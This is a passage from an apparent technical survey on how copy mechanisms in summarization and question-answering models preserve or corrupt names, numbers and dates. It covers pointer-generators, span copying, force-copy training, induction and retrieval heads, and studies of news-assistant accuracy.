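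Durmus and colleagues found that about 98% of the pointer-generator's sentences consisted entirely of material from the article, either copied directly, shortened by leaving out words, or joined from parts of different sentences. CNN/Daily Mail therefore provides good evidence that copying keeps names and numbers correct when the model shortens and joins sentences, but very little evidence about sentences that the model writes in its own words.

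Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, compared each summarization system with a control that was equally abstractive. Neither their baseline nor several recent methods for improving faithfulness consistently beat the control, so some of the reported gains may have come from staying closer to the source. Ladhak and colleagues then trained a selector to look for a summary that is both faithful and abstractive. It beat the control, which shows that a system can become more faithful without copying more.

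### When the model copies and when it generates

Even with an average p_gen of 0.17, the model might still copy ordinary words and generate the names, which matter most here. Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *To Point or Not to Point*, checked this by recording p_gen for every word that See and colleagues' trained model wrote on the CNN/Daily Mail test articles. They then used a statistical model to find which kinds of words were associated with high or low values.

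The type of word explained 59% of the variation in p_gen, more than any other group of factors. Proper names, currency symbols and numbers were strongly associated with copying, and punctuation with generation. The average p_gen was 0.204 for all words but 0.915 for end-of-sentence punctuation, which made up 92% of the words with a p_gen above 0.95.

The model learned, without labels, to copy the items most prone to substitution errors. It used its generator mainly to end a sentence early or to join two pieces. Wilber and colleagues also found that p_gen tended to be lower when the generator was uncertain about the next word, which fits how the switch is trained.

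They also tested what happens when the same trained model has to generate more. They replaced p_gen with

p*_gen = p_min + (1 − p_min) × p_gen

With p_min at 0, the model behaves as usual. With p_min at 0.75, copying can have a weight of at most 0.25, and with p_min at 1, the model cannot copy at all. One article was about the footballer Raheem Sterling, who was 20 and had scored six goals that season.

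| p_min | What the summary said about Sterling's age and goals |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.25 and 0.5 | Six goals, with no age given |
| 0.75 | Aged 20; six Premier League goals in one sentence and three goals in the next |
| 1 | Aged 19; four Premier League goals in one sentence and three goals in the next |

With p_min at 1, the summary also opened with an invented match between Manchester United and Manchester City. The wrong numbers are not in the article as Wilber and colleagues print it, so they are vocabulary or memory errors. Only the weight on copying changed, so the test shows more directly than a comparison of separate models that copying had kept these numbers correct.

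This probably exaggerates how badly a model trained without copying would do. When copying supplies most of the probability of a correct word in training, the generator gets only a small correction for that word, so this model's generator did not need to learn numbers well. Wilber and colleagues illustrate the effect with a few randomly chosen articles and do not count how often it occurs.

### Results on XSum

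XSum is the harder test of whether a pointer helps a model that has to write its own sentences. Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark unsupported words in summaries of 500 XSum articles and label each as an intrinsic hallucination (misrepresented material) or an extrinsic one (added material). A summary counted as having either type only if all three annotators marked at least one word as that type.

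| Summary written by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% |
| Pretrained Transformer | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% |
| Journalist (reference) | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% |

The pointer-generator had the fewest extrinsic hallucinations and the most intrinsic ones. Maynez and colleagues conclude that its copy mechanism is good at taking words from the source but cannot draw inferences. This would fit a model that avoids vocabulary errors but still makes selection errors.

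The statistical tests support only part of this conclusion. For intrinsic hallucinations, the journalists' sentences differed significantly from those of every model, but the models did not differ significantly from one another. For extrinsic hallucinations, the pointer-generator was significantly better than the convolutional network, but not significantly better than either Transformer. None of these models is a pointer-generator without copying, so even the significant difference could be due to something other than copying, such as the type of network.

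Annotators also found unsupported content in 76.9% of the journalists' own sentences. Most of it was probably true, since an opening sentence often gives a first name, an age or a place that the rest of the article does not repeat. A model trained on such examples learns to add similar details even when the text it is given does not contain them. Maynez and colleagues also had annotators check the unfaithful summaries against outside sources. Only 2.2% of the pointer-generator's extrinsic hallucinations were factual, compared with 6.6% for the pretrained model.

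Training on the journalists' sentences also pushes the switch towards generating, because many of their words don't appear in the article. Wilber and colleagues trained a pointer-generator on XSum and found an average p_gen of 0.828, about four times the value on CNN/Daily Mail. The model still tended to copy proper names and quotations, such as the name of the roller coaster Smiler, but otherwise behaved almost like a plain generator. Wilber and colleagues also note that the pointer added only about one ROUGE-1 point over a plain model on XSum. On CNN/Daily Mail it had added about five points, even without coverage.

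A pointer can't prevent many wrong names if the model seldom uses it. The pointer-generator wrote "Nigel Goldsmith" for Zac Goldsmith, in a sentence that called him the leader of UKIP and said he had been elected mayor of London. The article mentions UKIP, whose best-known leader was Nigel Farage, so the model may have recalled the first name from its training data.

Other annotators reached similar results. Pagnoni and colleagues checked outputs from the same XSum models and found factual errors in 96.9% of summaries from both the pointer-generator and the Transformer without pretraining, 89.8% from the convolutional network and 83.7% from the pretrained model. These rates are higher than those of Maynez and colleagues partly because a majority of annotators was enough to establish an error and unintelligible grammar counted as one. In Durmus and colleagues' test, the faithfulness score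 was 40.3% for the pointer-generator and 39.0% for the convolutional network, a negligible difference with 200 sentences each.

### Pretrained models without a pointer

Most of the best-performing models in these studies were pretrained and had no pointer. BART misrepresented the article only twice in Huang and colleagues' 150 summaries. BERTSum scored 95.0% for faithfulness on edited CNN/Daily Mail sentences, 25 points above the pointer-generator. Yet 39% of the three-word sequences in the BERTSum sentences that annotators judged did not appear in the article, compared with 13% for the pointer-generator. Faithful rewording therefore does not require an explicit copy mechanism. Huang and colleagues think pretraining is the main reason for the better results, because switching to the Transformer design alone had not improved ROUGE scores.

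Pretraining helped less on XSum, where BERTSum's faithfulness score was 60.5%. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), annotators rated summaries by humans and five current language models on scales from 1 to 5. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, though annotators found those of the GPT and Claude models more coherent. These ratings don't measure how many names or numbers were wrong.

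Encouraging a current model to stay closer to the source may still help. *BLooP* (2026) describes a method that, without extra training, makes a language model more likely to write pairs of words that occur in the source. Annotators compared 50 pairs of summaries by Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, written with and without the method. They judged the summary with BLooP more faithful in nine cases (18%) and the one without it more faithful in four (8%), and saw no difference in the other 37 (74%). With so few preferences either way, the difference could be due to chance.

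## Errors that copying leaves or introduces, and revised copy mechanisms

A pointer-generator gets a participant or a similar fact wrong in roughly one in ten news summaries. The copy mechanism causes some of these errors, and researchers have redesigned it to prevent them. Others would remain even if the model copied perfectly, because it can combine correctly copied words into a wrong answer.

### Names of several tokens

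The pointer-generator makes a new choice at every token, so a name can begin as one person and end as another. One pointer-generator wrote "Nigel Goldsmith" for Zac Goldsmith, although the article contained only the surname and not "Nigel". The decoder receives the previous word's vector but not the position it was copying from. If an article mentions two people called Andy, the word "andy" alone does not determine which surname should follow. Errors are also more likely in longer names. A model that gets each token right 95% of the time gets a three-token name right only 86% of the time. Newer models split rare words into pieces, so even one surname can take several choices.

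Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential Copying Networks*, had a model copy a whole phrase at once. It decides whether to copy, points to the first word of the phrase, and then points to the last word:

P(copy words s to e) = p_copy × P(start at s) × P(end at e, given s)

One of Zhou and colleagues' test sentences reports the death of Guyana's president, Cheddi Jagan. A model that copied word by word wrote "president jagan", while their new model copied "guyana 's president cheddi jagan" as a single span. In a baseball report, the word-by-word model left out the score, 10-9. Both errors are omissions, not substitutions. Zhou and colleagues say that choosing each word separately can also put unrelated words into a phrase, but none of their printed examples shows this. Copying spans raised ROUGE-L only from 43.58 to 44.06.

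Xiao and Carenini (2023), in *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, limited span copying to named entities. A separate program first finds the names in the source. The model, SpanCopy, can then select a whole entity in one step, as if it were a single word. It represents each entity by the average of its tokens' hidden states, gives it a score, and applies one softmax to the vocabulary and the entities together:

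probabilities = softmax[(1 − p_copy) × vocabulary scores, p_copy × entity scores]

The model copies an entity whole or not at all, so copying can no longer mix two names. But the model can still generate a wrong name from its vocabulary. The switch multiplies scores, not probabilities, so even when p_copy is 1, every vocabulary word has a score of 0, which still gives it some probability.

Xiao and Carenini added this mechanism to PEGASUS, a pretrained summarizer without a pointer. Without it, PEGASUS's summary of an article about Americans stranded in Yemen mentioned "CNN's Ivan Watson", who does not appear in the article. Xiao and Carenini think PEGASUS had learned from other articles to associate him with Yemen, which would make this a memory error. With SpanCopy added, the summary did not mention him.

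They measured source precision, the percentage of named entities in a summary that occur in the source. They repeated the experiment using only examples in which the source contained every entity in the human summary.

| Dataset | Human summaries | PEGASUS | SpanCopy | PEGASUS, supported examples only | SpanCopy, supported examples only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail | 80.4 | 89.9 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 94.6 |
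| XSum | 39.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 77.3 | 84.3 |
| Medical papers | 70.9 | 67.0 | 68.9 | 73.6 | 73.7 |
| Other scientific papers | 39.1 | 52.7 | 56.9 | 68.1 | 72.1 |

On the full datasets, SpanCopy gained about 2 points on average, with almost no change in ROUGE. On XSum, it gained less than 1 point with all examples but 7 points with only the supported ones. A better copy mechanism helps little when the human summaries contain names that the article lacks. Choosing the examples made a much larger difference than the copy mechanism. It raised the score of PEGASUS alone from 41.2 to 77.3, although the test articles also changed.

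Source precision also misses selection errors, because an entity counts as correct if it occurs anywhere in the source. An answer of 1964 instead of 1998 would count as correct. Another XSum article was about plans to move a statue of a Royal Marine from the seafront in Portsmouth. PEGASUS placed the statue in Hampshire, which is the right county but counts as an error because the article does not mention it. A version of SpanCopy that also predicts which entities belong in the summary copied the memorial's name correctly but treated it as an event, describing the marine as marching "during the Falklands War Memorial".

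### When the vocabulary outvotes the pointer

The pointer-generator adds the probabilities from copying and generation, so a confident generator can override a correct pointer. Suppose that the pointer puts 0.9 of its attention on the correct year, 1998, while the generator gives 1998 a probability of 0.05 and 1997, a year not in the passage, a probability of 0.5. If p_gen is 0.7, the totals are

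- 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.305 for 1998
- 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35 for 1997

The model writes 1997 although the pointer found the right year. With these figures, it does so whenever p_gen is above two thirds.

The switch has no direct information about whether copying or generating would give the right word, and it tends to favour the one with less uncertainty. On CNN/Daily Mail, Wilber and colleagues measured a correlation of −0.47 between p_gen and the generator's uncertainty, and of 0.12 between p_gen and the pointer's uncertainty. They suggest that generation may break ties when it is unclear which of several occurrences of a word the pointer should continue from. That could help with grammar, but a generator can also give a wrong year high probability because that year is common in the training data.

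Choi, Hwang and colleagues, in *May the Force Be with Your Copy Mechanism*, trained the switch directly. Their force-copy model replaces the usual loss with three separate penalties for each correct word w:

loss = −log P_vocab(w) − log(total attention on w) + switch penalty

The switch penalty is −log(1 − p_gen) if w occurs in the source and −log p_gen if it does not. The attention penalty applies only to words in the source. Because the penalties are separate, neither the generator nor the pointer gets less training when the other already predicts the word. This makes the generator less likely to give a wrong word a high probability when the pointer is right.

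A second version, force-copy-unk, trains the switch to copy only words missing from the vocabulary. It keeps the attention penalty for every word that occurs in the source, so the model still learns where those words appear.

Choi and colleagues tested both versions on news summaries and on reports of basketball and baseball games written from tables of statistics. For the summaries, they measured copy precision, or how well the words that a summary shares with the article match the human summary. For the sports reports, they used a program to extract the stated facts and check them against the table.

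| Model | Copy precision, news | Correct facts, basketball | Correct facts, baseball | Average weight on copying, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 47.80% | 87.1% | 79.1% | 0.773 |
| Force-copy | 47.81% | 93.3% | 82.5% | 0.848 |
| Force-copy-unk | 48.84% | 95.4% | 84.5% | 0.018 |

In the basketball reports, the share of wrong facts fell from 12.9% to 6.7% with force-copy and to 4.6% with force-copy-unk. The program that counted these errors also marked 3.9% of the facts in human-written reports as wrong, so some of the remaining errors may be correct facts that it misjudged.

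Force-copy-unk, the best model for the sports reports, hardly copied at all. In a separate check of numbers in the basketball reports, it generated every number from its vocabulary and got 83.7% right. The ordinary pointer-generator got 80.4% right when it mostly copied and 77.6% when it mostly generated. Choi and colleagues credit the attention penalty, which trains the model to attend to the right entry even when it generates the number from its vocabulary. This suggests that much of the benefit of a copy mechanism comes from learning which entry to attend to.

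The results for news were less clear. Force-copy improved copy precision by a hundredth of a point. Copy precision is also a weak measure of substitution errors, because it measures whether the model chose the same words as a person, not whether it used them correctly. When people compared summaries of 50 articles, they judged force-copy more factual than the pointer-generator in 16.0% of comparisons and less factual in 4.7%. Force-copy-unk had the highest copy precision, but they judged it more factual than the pointer-generator in 11.3% of comparisons and less factual in 20.7%.

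Choi and colleagues attribute the difference to how much each model copies. Almost any word in a news article can be copied, whereas only names and values can be copied from a table. About 83% of the words in the human news summaries also occur in the article, so force-copy learns to copy nearly everything. Its summary of an Arsenal match began with the copied claim that "no other scoreline could have emphasised" the team's ambitions, but never gave the score. The summaries from the pointer-generator and force-copy-unk both included Arsenal's 1-0 win.

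### Words that have to change form

A pointer copies a word exactly as it appears in the source. If the source has "closure" and the summary needs "closes", the model has to generate the word from its vocabulary. *Improving Latent Alignment in Text Summarization by Generalizing the Pointer Generator* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) lets the model edit the word it points to.

Their Generalized Pointer Generator starts with the vector of the source word, xᵢ. A small network computes a second vector, r, for the change that the context requires, such as from a noun to a verb. The model adds the two and compares the sum with the vector of every word in the vocabulary:

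Eᵢ(w) = softmax((xᵢ + r) · v_w)

Here v_w is the vector of word w, and Eᵢ(w) is the probability of turning source word i into w. The final probability is

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × [a₁E₁(w) + a₂E₂(w) + … ]

In an ordinary pointer-generator, Eᵢ(w) is 1 if w is the word at position i and 0 otherwise. The new design also allows values in between. Addition can work because the difference between two word vectors often reflects how the words are related. For example, the difference between the vectors for "man" and "king" is close to that between the vectors for "woman" and "queen".

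The model learned to turn "jordan" into "jordanian", "relatives" into "family" and "abducted" into "kidnapped". It also turned "death row" into "deaths row", with 98% of the weight on pointing. Shen and colleagues note that it edits one token at a time, so it cannot treat a phrase such as "death row prisoner" as a unit. They did not test dates, but a date such as 5/3/1998 would be harder still. To write it out, the model would have to turn 3 into "March", or 5 into "May" if the source is American, and possibly change the order.

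Editing also brings back the risk that pointing had removed. Shen and colleagues describe a relation vector of zero as an exact copy, but the softmax still gives some probability to every word with a similar vector. In the earlier example with three years, the output vectors are (2, 0.5) for 1998, (2, 0.4) for 1997 and (2, −0.5) for 1964. If the pointer points to 1998 and the relation vector r is zero, the results are as follows.

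| Output word | Score | Generalized pointer | Ordinary pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 4.25 | 39% | 100% |
| 1997 | 4.20 | 37% | 0% |
| 1964 | 3.75 | 24% | 0% |

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, and training can separate the years more sharply than this. But a vocabulary error can now occur even when the model points to the right word and puts no weight on generation.

In practice, the model was not less faithful. Annotators judged summaries of 100 news texts, and the table shows the share they found faithful.

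| Summary written by | Faithful |
|---|---|
| Plain model | 61% |
| Pointer-generator | 65% |
| Generalized Pointer Generator | 74% |
| The same model without ordinary generation | 78% |
| Human | 92% |

With 100 texts, each model's score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the full model's lead over the pointer-generator could be due to chance. Better pointing may explain some of the lead. In 53% of cases, the full model's strongest attention fell on the source word that people had matched to the output word, compared with 44% for the pointer-generator.

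One article was about the basketball player Lamar Odom, who was hospitalized after collapsing in Nevada. The plain model's output had him dying at 83, and the pointer-generator's had him arrested in California. The Generalized Pointer Generator's output correctly had him unconscious in Nevada, but it changed the NBA to the "american basketball association", a similar but incorrect name.

The ordinary pointer brought little benefit in these experiments. Shen and colleagues split rare words into pieces, which leaves no unknown words. The pointer-generator scored only 0.4 ROUGE-L points above the plain model on CNN/Daily Mail and slightly below it on XSum. They conclude that a plain model can learn most copying by itself when there are no unknown words.

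### True fragments in a false sentence

Copying preserves the source's words but not the connections between them. In another of Shen and colleagues' examples, a woman had accused the British queen's representative in Australia of rape, and her surviving relatives wanted to withdraw a lawsuit against him. The pointer-generator wrote that the "surviving relatives of british queen 's representative" wanted to withdraw it. It took all of these words from the source, but it described the woman's relatives as his.

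*Analyzing Sentence Fusion in Abstractive Summarization* (Lebanoff, Muchovej and colleagues, 2019) examines summary sentences that combine two sentences of an article. Annotators judged 500 such sentences from five models and found that 38.3% introduced incorrect facts. The error rate depended on how the model had joined the two sentences.

| How the model combined the two sentences | Faithful |
|---|---|
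| Joined parts of similar length | 82.6% |
| Joined a longer part to a shorter one | 69.4% |
| Replaced a name or description with one from the other sentence | 53.1% |
| Other ways | 25.2% |

When the pointer-generator combined source sentences, the result was faithful 76.9% of the time, compared with 56.9% for Bottom-Up, which copies shorter pieces. But only 6% of the pointer-generator's sentences combined two source sentences, compared with 32% in human summaries, so it mostly avoids errors in combining sentences by not combining them. The 76.9% figure also comes from only 37 sentences, and Lebanoff and colleagues report that their annotators often disagreed.

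They conclude that a model needs to identify both what is worth copying and what can be merged. *Learning to Fuse Sentences with Transformers for Summarization* (2020) proposes doing this by giving the model information about points of correspondence, which are expressions that tie two sentences together, such as a name in one sentence and a pronoun for the same person in the other.

Whole sentences can mislead as well. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people check 1,600 summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail articles by 16 extractive systems. The checkers found a problem in 30.3% of the summaries. One article described an Indian army team's plan to remove rubbish from Mount Everest and mentioned that more than 200 climbers had died trying to climb it. A system that extracts parts of sentences put "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before "to clean up the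 trash", which wrongly suggested that they had died collecting it.

Most of the 30.3% had less serious problems. The most common, in 15.4% of summaries, was a word such as "he" or "that" with nothing clear to refer to. Only 3.9% had a word that referred to the wrong thing, and 1.1% had a false connection like the one about Everest. In this test, extraction therefore seldom produced false statements but often produced unclear ones.

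A written answer usually has to combine wording from the question with a fact from the passage. Yang, Zhang and Zhao (2021), in *Multi-span Style Extraction for Generative Reading Comprehension*, built such answers entirely from spans. Their system, MUSST, answered the MS MARCO question "how long should a central air conditioner last" with "a central air conditioner should last for 10 to 20 years", taking "10 to 20 years" from the start of the passage.

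To create training data, a program breaks each human answer into grammatical phrases and finds the largest ones that occur in the question or the passage. It joins these phrases and discards the example if the result differs too much from the human answer. MUSST then learns to predict the start and end of up to nine spans, followed by a stop signal. It can't make a vocabulary error because it doesn't generate words from a vocabulary.

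| System | ROUGE-L, development questions |
|---|---|
| One span from the passage | 53.10 |
| Plain sequence-to-sequence model | 56.42 |
| MUSST | 66.24 |

MUSST had an advantage in this comparison because it started from a pretrained model, ALBERT, while the sequence-to-sequence model was a standard Transformer. On the official test questions, MUSST scored 48.0, slightly below the 49.6 scored by Masque, Nishida and colleagues' pointer-generator. Building answers from spans therefore worked almost as well as a good pointer-generator.

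MUSST also does nothing to prevent the wrong spans from being joined. It predicts each span from the same encoded text, and earlier choices affect later ones only by ruling out the positions already used. It could wrongly join "the death penalty was abolished in" to "1964" even though every word comes from the question or passage. Yang and colleagues did not count such errors.

### Answers that the passage does not contain

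Some questions require a calculation. According to the death-penalty passage, the United Kingdom carried out its last executions in 1964 and abolished the penalty in 1998. If someone asks how many years passed in between, the answer is 1998 − 1964 = 34. The passage does not contain the number 34, so there is nothing to point to. In the formula of See and colleagues, the copying term is zero wherever the attention falls:

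P(34) = p_gen × P_vocab(34) + (1 − p_gen) × 0

A pure pointer network or a system that only extracts spans therefore gives the right answer a probability of zero. The Generalized Pointer Generator could in principle edit 1998 into 34, but it would then be generating the answer rather than copying it.

A mixed model can still generate 34, but copying makes that answer less likely. If p_gen is 0.3 and the generator is completely certain of 34, then 34 has a total probability of 0.3. If the pointer divides its attention equally between the two years in the calculation, each year gets 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, so the model answers with one of the years. The cap on generated words that prevented the model from answering 1997 in an earlier example here prevents it from giving the correct answer. With attention divided this way, the model answers 34 only if p_gen is above one third.

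Training can teach the switch to choose generation over copying when a question begins "how many years", but the generator would still have to do the subtraction from a blend of the two years' hidden states. A safer design would have the pointer copy the two years, which it does well, and leave the subtraction to an ordinary calculator. If the pointer selected 1608 instead of 1964, however, the calculator would subtract correctly and still return the wrong answer, 390.

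Computed answers are also harder to check. A program that flags every number missing from the passage would catch 1997, but it would flag the correct 34 too.

### Passages that are wrong

A pointer that copies perfectly also copies the passage's mistakes, so making a pointer more accurate only makes it repeat them more reliably. Given the text that dates Google's founding to 2001, a pointer that works as intended outputs 2001, which matches the passage but is wrong.

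None of the copy mechanisms described here estimates whether a statement is true, and neither does a ranker such as the one in Masque, since a page with a false date can still be relevant to the question. Reading several passages helps only if most of them are right, because a false date repeated on three pages can get more total attention than a true one that appears once.

A model could also correct the passage from memory, but early models would have introduced far more errors than they removed. Maynez and colleagues found that almost none of the material the pointer-generator added to its XSum summaries was factual.

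### Better copying or better reading

A better copier can help when the model has found the right item but fails to write it correctly. This happens when the model assembles a name from separate tokens, or when the pointer selects the right word but the generator's output overrides it. A better copier can also help with words that need a new form, though with some added risk. It cannot help when the model copies every word correctly but connects them wrongly, or when it points to the wrong date, such as 1964 instead of 1998. To avoid those errors, the model has to match names and dates to events more accurately. Training methods such as REAG, which teaches the encoder to mark the evidence, aim to improve this. Computed answers also need arithmetic, and detecting a false statement in the passage requires a second source.

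Yang and colleagues measured how closely an answer made of spans could match the human answer if a program with access to that answer chose the spans. Their results give a rough idea of how much each part matters in MS MARCO.

| Who chose the passage and the spans | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Correct passage, spans chosen to match the human answer | 90.19 |
| Correct passage, spans chosen by MUSST | 75.39 |
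| Passage and spans chosen by MUSST | 66.24 |

Being limited to existing words lowered MUSST's ROUGE-L score by about 10 points out of 100. Choosing the wrong spans lowered it by another 15, and choosing the wrong passage lowered it by 9. MUSST therefore lost more than twice as many points by choosing the wrong text as by being unable to write new words. Not all of these points represent errors, because ROUGE-L also penalizes harmless differences in wording.

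## How current language models copy from context, and when they take the wrong item

Most current language models have no pointer, generation probability or separate weight on copying, but they learn during ordinary training to copy names, numbers and dates from a passage. They sometimes copy the wrong item, or answer from what they learned in training instead of from the passage. Experiments on the models' internals have begun to explain these errors.

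### Why explicit pointers disappeared

The pointer's most obvious advantage was that it could write words missing from the vocabulary. Current models rarely need a pointer for this because they split rare words into subword tokens, short pieces that combine to spell almost any word. A model without "thiem" in its vocabulary might write "th" and then "iem". Shen and colleagues found that an ordinary pointer added very little to models that already used subword tokens.

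The other change was the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The pointer-generator of See and colleagues computed one set of attention weights over the source at each step. A large Transformer has dozens of layers, each with many attention heads, and every head computes its own weights over the earlier text. The passage, the question and the answer so far form one sequence, called the context. For each token in the context, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. A head reads from the streams of earlier tokens and adds its result to the current token's stream. After the last layer, the model uses the current token's stream to score every token in the vocabulary.

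A head can therefore copy a token by raising its score, but it can't reserve a share of the probability for copying, as a pointer-generator does. Copying always competes with everything else the model has learned. Suppose a head adds 5 points to the score of "1998". Because of the softmax, this multiplies the odds of 1998 against any other token by about 148. If 1997 was 50 times as probable as 1998 before, 1998 is now about three times as probable as 1997. But if training had made 1997 a thousand times as probable, it would still be nearly seven times as probable as 1998.

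### Induction heads and retrieval heads

The simplest copying mechanism that researchers have found in Transformers is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes as a pair of attention heads in different layers. If the context contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again, the pair predicts B. Suppose a passage mentions "Dominic Thiem", and the model has just written "Dominic" in its answer. Treating each name as one token, the process is as follows:

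1. While the model reads the passage, a head in an earlier layer attends from "Thiem" to the token before it. The stream at "Thiem" now also records that "Dominic" came just before.
2. After the model writes "Dominic", a head in a later layer looks for a position that records "Dominic" as its previous token, and finds "Thiem".
3. This second head adds information about "Thiem" to the current stream, which raises the score of "Thiem" as the next token.

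*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers because "Thiem" and the second "Dominic" have no information in common at first, so the later head alone would have nothing to match. It also stresses that induction heads are regular attention heads that learn the procedure in standard training.

An induction head is good at completing a name the model has started, but it does not determine which name the model starts. When two people in the passage share a first name, it also does not determine which surname follows. The word-by-word pointer had the same problem.

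Later work found a second kind of induction head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes token-level heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept-level heads, which copy whole words, including words made of several tokens. The concept-level heads also handle tasks such as translating a word, so they seem to carry its meaning as well as its spelling. When Feucht and colleagues disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Paraphrasing an ordinary verb may be harmless, but a set score such as 3-6 has to be copied exactly. Exact numbers and unfamiliar surnames may therefore depend more on the token-level heads, which the paper found to be vital for copying nonsense tokens.

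To answer a question, a model also has to find the right place in a long text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified attention heads that do this, called retrieval heads. In the test, the model must answer a question using a sentence (the "needle") hidden among irrelevant passages (the "haystack"). *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), which trains models to make better use of these heads, describes how they are detected. As the model writes the answer, a program counts how often each head attends to the needle token that the model is writing, which is called a copy-paste operation. If a head does this for six tokens of a ten-token answer, its score is 0.6. Heads that score above a chosen threshold count as retrieval heads.

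The 2024 study found that further-trained versions of a model, such as a chat version, used the same retrieval heads as the original. It also suggests that some methods of compressing a long context lead to factual errors because they remove what the retrieval heads need.

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the copy-paste score can miss heads that find relevant text which the model then rephrases or reasons about. It also cites evidence that heads identified in one domain do not carry over well to others. Because the test places the needle among irrelevant passages, which contain few plausible alternatives, it provides little evidence about how a model chooses 1998 over 1964 when both are in the same sentence.

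*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) brings back the explicit pointer by adding a separate copying component to a Transformer. The researchers tested it on a random sequence followed by an exact repeat, so that only copying could predict the second half. They counted a head as an induction head if it put, on average, more than 0.3 of its attention on the correct token. At a length of 128 tokens, ordinary models had 13 to 15 induction heads, while the models with the copying component had 4 and copied better. The component seems to do copying that ordinary models spread across many heads. But like the needle test, this one measures exact reproduction, not whether a model chooses correctly between similar items.

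### How often assistants get facts from their sources wrong

The largest studies of how assistants treat their sources come from news broadcasters. In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and told them to use BBC articles where possible. According to Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced incorrect statements, numbers or dates. Of the quotations attributed to BBC articles, 13% differed from the original or did not appear in the article.

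The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then ran a larger study with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four assistants. Their journalists judged 2,709 answers and found a significant problem in 45%. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems. The accuracy figure for each assistant was between 18% and 22%. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. The rate was 4% for Copilot and 20% for Gemini.

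Among the BBC's own answers, the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% of 362 in the first round to 25% of 237 in the second. This suggests some improvement, but a difference of this size could be due to chance, and the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants. Companies have since replaced the models behind these products, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the figures describe the assistants as they were in mid-2025.

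None of these percentages measures substitution errors alone, because "accuracy" also covers events in the wrong order, false causes and faulty logic. The assistants also searched the web themselves, so the text they retrieved did not always contain the correct fact. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion to the EBU study, sorts accuracy errors into eight types, with examples but no counts. The cases below come from the two EBU publications, and the causes in the last column are inferences from the examples.

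| Assistant's answer | Correct information | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Francis is the current pope (ChatGPT) | Leo XIV, as in the cited source | Memory error |
| Volodymyr Zelensky called the minerals deal "balanced and fair" (ChatGPT) | Minister Yulia Svyrydenko said it, as in the cited source | Selection error |
| The US plans to rename the Persian Gulf (ChatGPT) | The Gulf of Mexico | Vocabulary or memory error |
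| NATO has 30 members (Copilot) | 32, but the cited 2023 article was out of date | Not a substitution: the answer follows its source |
| Seven bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe" (ChatGPT) | Seven in the UK alone | Right number with the wrong place |

Counting wrong numbers would miss the errors in the last two cases. Copilot copied an old article correctly, and ChatGPT reported the right number of bird flu cases, so a program that looked for each figure in the source would have passed both answers.

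Misquotations can also leave the facts intact. In a BBC article, the head of the Unite union said that members could not afford "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". Perplexity kept the figure and the quotation marks but changed the wording to "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". This resembles the paraphrasing that Feucht and colleagues produced by disabling token-level heads, though nobody has shown that the cause was the same.

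Assistants did worse on questions for which sources gave many competing answers. The EBU study found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake, but in 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. Both questions ask for a number. Sources agree on the number of host countries, but the death toll rose from one report to the next, so an assistant that read several articles had to match each figure to its date.

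More recent models also struggle with supplied text when it is long and disorderly. *CL-bench Life* (2026) gave ten leading models 405 tasks based on material such as group chats, personal notes and activity logs, which contained everything needed to solve them. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3% of the tasks, and the average was 13.8%. Longer contexts were not much harder than shorter ones, so length alone does not explain the failures. In group chats, models often confused who was who and what people were referring to. Confusing speakers can lead a model to select the wrong item, but the tasks also require planning and calculation, so most of the failures may not involve a wrong name.

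### Selection errors as failures of binding

To choose the right item, a model must track which attribute belongs to which entity, such as which year belongs to the abolition of the death penalty. Researchers call the model's internal link between the two "binding".

In *Ref-Long*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025) separate finding an item from knowing where it belongs, two abilities that a needle test combines. They inserted sentences about a penguin counting stars into a set of documents, then asked which documents contained a given number. On the hardest version, GPT-4o listed exactly the right documents 85% of the time when there were 8 documents, but only 19% when there were 24. On a sample of 50 tasks with 24 documents, human annotators scored 92% and GPT-4o 14%. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its scores are of historical interest.

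Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined how models find an item that a text pairs with another. They used lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by questions such as "What does Tim love?" Earlier research suggested that models rely on position, locating Tim in the fourth group and then retrieving the drink from that group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models use three signals.

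- The positional signal gives the place of the group in the list.
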